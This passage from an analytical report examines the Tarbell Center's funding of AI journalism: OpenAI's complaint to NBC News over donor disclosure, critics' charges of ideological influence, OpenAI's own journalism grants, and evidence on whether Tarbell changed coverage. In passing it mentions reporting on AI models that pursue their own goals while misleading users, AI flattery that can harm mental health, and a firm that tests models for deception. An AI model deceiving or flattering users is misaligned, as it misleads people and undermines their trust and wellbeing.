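The sample is small, and twelve of the thirteen stories come from a fundraising page, so the choice may reflect that page's audience. The page mentions deepfake nudes, biased algorithms and scams before pandemics and extinction, while Tarbell's appeal on Manifund starts with bioterrorism, loss of control and mass unemployment. If Tarbell picked the stories to suit the first page's readers, the list would understate its interest in catastrophe. But none of the three grant projects it chose to show donors on Manifund (the Anduril investigation, "Power Hungry"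 and the *Le Monde* explainer) is mainly about catastrophe either.

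## The dispute over funding and the effect on press coverage

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

After NBC News published its October 2025 story about OpenAI's subpoenas, OpenAI complained privately to the network about who had paid the reporter. The company pointed out that the Future of Life Institute, which the story mentions, is one of Tarbell's donors. NBC then added a note to the article without announcing the change, as Tani reported that December. According to the Washington Examiner, the note stated that Tarbell pays the fellow's salary and that the institute partly funds Tarbell. OpenAI declined to discuss the complaint with Tani.

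OpenAI was right that readers should have known the institute had given money to Tarbell, which paid the story's author. The story was about whether OpenAI was trying to silence its critics, and the institute was one of them. Tarbell asks newsrooms to disclose its support, but even a note naming Tarbell would have left out the institute, so readers would have had to look up Tarbell's donors to see the conflict.

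The financial link is weak. The Future of Life Institute gave its $150,000 for reporting grants, whereas the NBC reporter was a fellow. That restriction matters only if Tarbell would otherwise have spent less on reporting grants. If it would have spent the same anyway, the gift freed $150,000 of other donors' money for fellows' pay, enough to cover about two of the 16 fellows in the 2025 class.

The complaint would have been stronger if a grantee had written the story. The institute's gift equaled more than two-fifths of the $350,000 Tarbell planned to award in reporting grants in 2025. The institute also suggested topics for the grants, including lobbying over AI policy and "the inner workings of leading AI companies", which are close to what NBC covered.

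OpenAI confirmed the subpoenas, so readers don't have to trust the reporter's neutrality on the main fact. The framing, including a headline about silencing nonprofits, reflects the judgment of the reporter and editors, which the disclosure helps readers assess.

Journalism ethics guidance would not have required NBC to drop the story. NYU Ethics and Journalism's *Ethically Navigating Editorial Relationships with Newsroom Donors* advises reporters to treat a donor who becomes a subject or source no more or less favorably than anyone else. In November 2026 the Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit in Florida, released model policies for foundations that fund news. The announcement in Editor and Publisher, *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*, notes that funders' board members, staff and donors often have ties to organizations in the news. Poynter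 does not consider such ties inherently wrong but wants funders to have clear policies for them. NBC's mistake was disclosing late, which allowed OpenAI to shift attention from its subpoenas to the reporter's salary.

Crosson told Tani it was revealing that OpenAI was "attempting to discredit independent reporting instead of addressing the factual findings". An unnamed executive at an outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought this was "just OpenAI looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Both responses fairly answer an attack on the reporting, but neither explains why the disclosure was missing.

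### The wider objection

The complaint was part of a larger dispute over how quickly companies should develop AI and under what rules. People who want fast development with few restrictions, often called accelerationists, believe newsrooms accept free labor and favor one ideology in return. A similar argument had already come up about Congress. In 2023 Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which it said Open Philanthropy had "effectively created", was funding fellows who worked on AI in the offices of Senate Democrats.

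In November 2025 the Washington Examiner, a conservative outlet, criticized Tarbell. It reviewed the 2025 fellows' articles and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent topics. It also listed articles about chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, risks to sensitive data, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the electricity that data centers use. Only one subject on its list, models that pursue their own goals while misleading users, is closely connected to loss of control, and most of the others would interest editors unfamiliar with effective altruism.

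The review also had no comparison group. Anyone who covers AI full-time will often write about safety and regulation, so the finding would mean more if fellows did so more often than other AI reporters at the same outlets. The Washington Examiner acknowledged a handful of positive stories but objected that the same fellows often wrote negative ones too. Its example looks like ordinary beat reporting. The fellow at the *South China Morning Post* reported in October that AI had made a Chinese company's research more efficient, and a few days later covered a study that found flattery by AI models could harm mental health.

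It also argues that negative headlines attract more readers and often suit effective altruists. But if readers prefer bad news, editors have a commercial reason to publish it whether or not a donor is involved.

The Washington Examiner's point about staffing is stronger. NBC News announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after it took on a fellow whose salary Tarbell was paying. When a newsroom is shrinking, a subsidized beat can survive while others are cut. Even if every story were accurate and independently edited, the newsroom would still be publishing more about AI than it would have paid for itself. Crosson replied that fellows and their newsrooms have complete autonomy, but autonomy over what fellows write doesn't show that the newsrooms would have hired them without the subsidy.

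Tani gave Tarbell more credit, praising the fellows' scoops and saying OpenAI deserved strong scrutiny. But he warned that editors "may want to think twice" about journalists paid by an outside group with an ideological point of view, especially when trust in the media is at a record low. He also acknowledged that news organizations already take a cut of sales of products they recommend. Tani disclosed that Semafor had ended its own Tarbell placement earlier that year but did not give a reason. An expert on nonprofit media ethics declined to comment to him because of ties to one of the organizations involved.

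Naina Bajekal of Coefficient Giving disputed that the foundation's position was ideological. She told Tani that AI had enormous potential but could pose unprecedented risks, and called this "a common-sense view shared by leaders across the political spectrum". Even if she is right, the foundation bases its funding choices on that view, so newsrooms have the same reason to disclose it.

Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a polemic against Tarbell, mainly argues that choosing which pitches to fund is a form of editorial power. It says that Tarbell's staff make the final decision on a grant when the judges disagree. The argument holds for grants but much less for fellowships. The $7,600 is Dossier's figure for Tarbell's average payment per article. That is a little over a month's pay for a fellow on the lowest current salary, which is not much for an investigation that takes several months.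 Dossier also accuses Tarbell of buying coverage that treats AI as a "slow-motion apocalypse". That description doesn't fit the stories that can be tied to Tarbell, since at most five of the thirteen are about catastrophe.

Dossier also describes Dustin Moskovitz as a major shareholder in OpenAI's rival Anthropic. If so, the person behind Tarbell's largest donor could profit from stories that damage OpenAI. This would be a more serious conflict of interest than the institute's $150,000. Tani mentions only that the foundation has ties to Anthropic, a company he says fellows have also criticized.

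Tarbell's appeal to donors on Manifund supports the critics better than the complaint to NBC does. The appeal listed journalists' skepticism about AI risk among the reasons newsrooms would probably fail to cover AI urgently enough, and attributed that skepticism mainly to journalists not engaging with the evidence. Tarbell said it wanted the press to treat AI at least as urgently as climate change, and every major newsroom to have a team that deeply understands the large-scale risks. Tarbell therefore hopes to change what journalists think, though through training and funding, not by directing their stories. This is consistent with its promise not to select fellows for their ideology, because a reporter can study the evidence and remain a skeptic. Still, an editor who takes on a fellow should know that Tarbell selected and taught that person with this goal in mind.

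Other funders of AI journalism have almost the opposite worry. The Pulitzer Center's announcement of new fellows, *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, accuses large technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and pushing "inevitability and extinction narratives". It does not mention Tarbell. Dossier considers talk of catastrophe a weapon against the AI industry, while the Pulitzer Center associates it with the industry itself and wants more reporting on AI's "real and current impact".

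The Pulitzer Center's nine fellows for 2026-27 receive up to $25,000 each to investigate subjects such as data centers, surveillance and the models that governments use to make decisions. The funders include the MacArthur Foundation, the Ford Foundation and Omidyar Network. Each fellow must also plan how to get the findings to communities and policymakers who can use them. The Pulitzer Center thus also makes its own judgment about which AI stories matter, and it says more explicitly than Tarbell that it wants them to have an effect. One of its fellows works at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, which has also hosted Tarbell fellows.

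### OpenAI's own spending on journalism

OpenAI also funds journalism. According to Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news*, OpenAI has committed $5 million in cash and $3 million in technology credits over two years to the American Journalism Project, which supports nonprofit local newsrooms. A 2023 deal provided $5 million in cash and $5 million in credits, and under it the project made grants to 31 of the more than 50 news organizations it supports. The two deals' cash totals $10 million, the same amount that Tarbell has pledged in institutional grants.

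Most of OpenAI's journalism funding helps newsrooms use AI, while Tarbell funds reporting on it. Newsrooms in the project have built tools for fundraising, data analysis and translation. OpenAI also supports a program at the Lenfest Institute for Journalism that gives large regional newspapers grants, AI credits and help from engineers. *Lenfest AI Fellow spotlight* (Lenfest Institute, 2026) profiles a fellow working on how AI can help investigative newsrooms handle information from their communities. Someone building such a tool has less influence over coverage of OpenAI than a reporter on the AI beat does. But a newsroom that comes to rely on OpenAI's money and products may be reluctant to offend the company.

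OpenAI also has a message to promote. Tom Rubin, its chief of intellectual property and content, told Axios that the company was committed to these partnerships because they "demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". Its deal with Axios is closer to Tarbell's model because the money helps Axios open local newsrooms in cities such as Pittsburgh and Kansas City. Axios disclosed the deal at the end of its article and said it has editorial independence, much as Tarbell's partners do.

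The *Seattle Times* takes part in the Lenfest program and is also listed as a partner newsroom on the Tarbell Center's fellowship page, so it has links to both funders. If money from anyone with a stake in the AI debate made a newsroom's coverage unreliable, that would apply to OpenAI's partners as well as Tarbell's. A more workable rule is for newsrooms to disclose all such funding in the stories it might affect.

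The dispute doesn't seem to have deterred newsrooms from working with Tarbell. As of late 2026, its partners also include NPR, CBS News, CNBC, *USA Today*, *Fortune* and TechCrunch. When Tani reported the $10 million pledge that October, he described Tarbell in the first sentence as "close to the AI safety movement", so newsrooms that apply for the money very likely know about the connection.

### Has coverage of AI risk changed?

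Tarbell's fellowship grew over the same years that AI became much bigger news, so a rise in stories about AI risk would not show that Tarbell caused it. Editors would have wanted more AI reporters anyway. Growing interest in AI could also have helped Tarbell grow, because it gives donors a reason to fund Tarbell and newsrooms a reason to take its fellows.

In a November 2025 review that Manifund reproduces, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, wrote that he wasn't sure the field needed more investment or that people trying to do this work needed fellowships. He said there was more technology reporting every day and he had no trouble finding material. If he is right, some fellows would have covered AI anyway, and Tarbell mainly changed who paid them. He still thought Tarbell was fairly unusual, said journalism in general needed to improve, and would have been fine with donors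 giving Tarbell much more money.

A better test would measure the share of each outlet's AI stories that deal with risk before, during and after a fellow's placement, and compare it with the share at similar outlets that had no fellow. Newsrooms that ask for a fellow may already be planning to cover AI more, so it would help to compare them with newsrooms that asked for a fellow but didn't get one. The test should also count the fellow's articles separately, because a fellow might write twenty stories about AI safety without changing how colleagues cover it. A fellow might also do work that the newsroom would otherwise have hired someone else to do. Tarbell's own target, to support 10,000 high-quality stories by 2030, measures its output and would not show whether its funding changed coverage.

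Tarbell's influence on the profession might last longer than the effect of any single story. According to Manifund, Tarbell reported in 2025 that 42 percent of its full-time alumni had gone on to journalism jobs at leading outlets. The two classes that had finished by then had five and seven fellows, so the figure probably represents five of the twelve. Others were freelancing, had left journalism or had stayed at their host newsroom for another year at Tarbell's expense.

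Five hires is a respectable result for a new program, but some of the five would probably have found such jobs anyway, since Tarbell picked them from a large field of candidates. Nathaniel Popper became an editor at Bloomberg after his residency and can influence more stories there than a single reporter can. But he already had a strong career, so he too would probably have found such a job without Tarbell's support.

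The best evidence about the quality of the Tarbell journalists' work comes from Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior. Several of them had contacted him for articles, and he wrote on Manifund that they "often ask better questions and write better articles than their senior colleagues". He explained that they had read the research paper, made far fewer factual errors than he was used to and asked critical questions about the limits of the work. He said he did not mean that they shared his opinions.

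Hobbhahn's account is more useful than general praise because he can judge whether an article describes his research correctly. However, he wrote it to explain why he was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, which later returned the money. He was also comparing specialists with the average journalist who calls him, and a reporter who covers AI full-time should be more accurate whoever pays the salary. His account makes it plausible that Tarbell improves coverage of technical research, but it offers little evidence about whether newsrooms cover AI risk more often or take it more seriously.

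Marcus Abramovitch, another donor, had heard from a couple of people who liked Tarbell's reporters. But he worried that Tarbell wanted to grow too quickly and had not been very cost-effective, though he admitted he had not done many calculations.

Tarbell also points out that the *New York Times*, the *Financial Times*, Politico and others have cited its publication Transformer. The citations show that journalists at large outlets read Transformer, which may have drawn their attention to particular stories.

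Official responses are weaker evidence of influence. The General Services Administration bought Grok despite FedScoop's early report, and Clearview's European fines remained unpaid after Solomon's investigation. The subpoena story has had a clearer effect on other journalists. In a 2026 interview, Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project said that OpenAI had also asked about every potential investor his group had spoken to. Futurism's article on the interview cited NBC's count of the subpoenaed nonprofits, the main new information in NBC's report.
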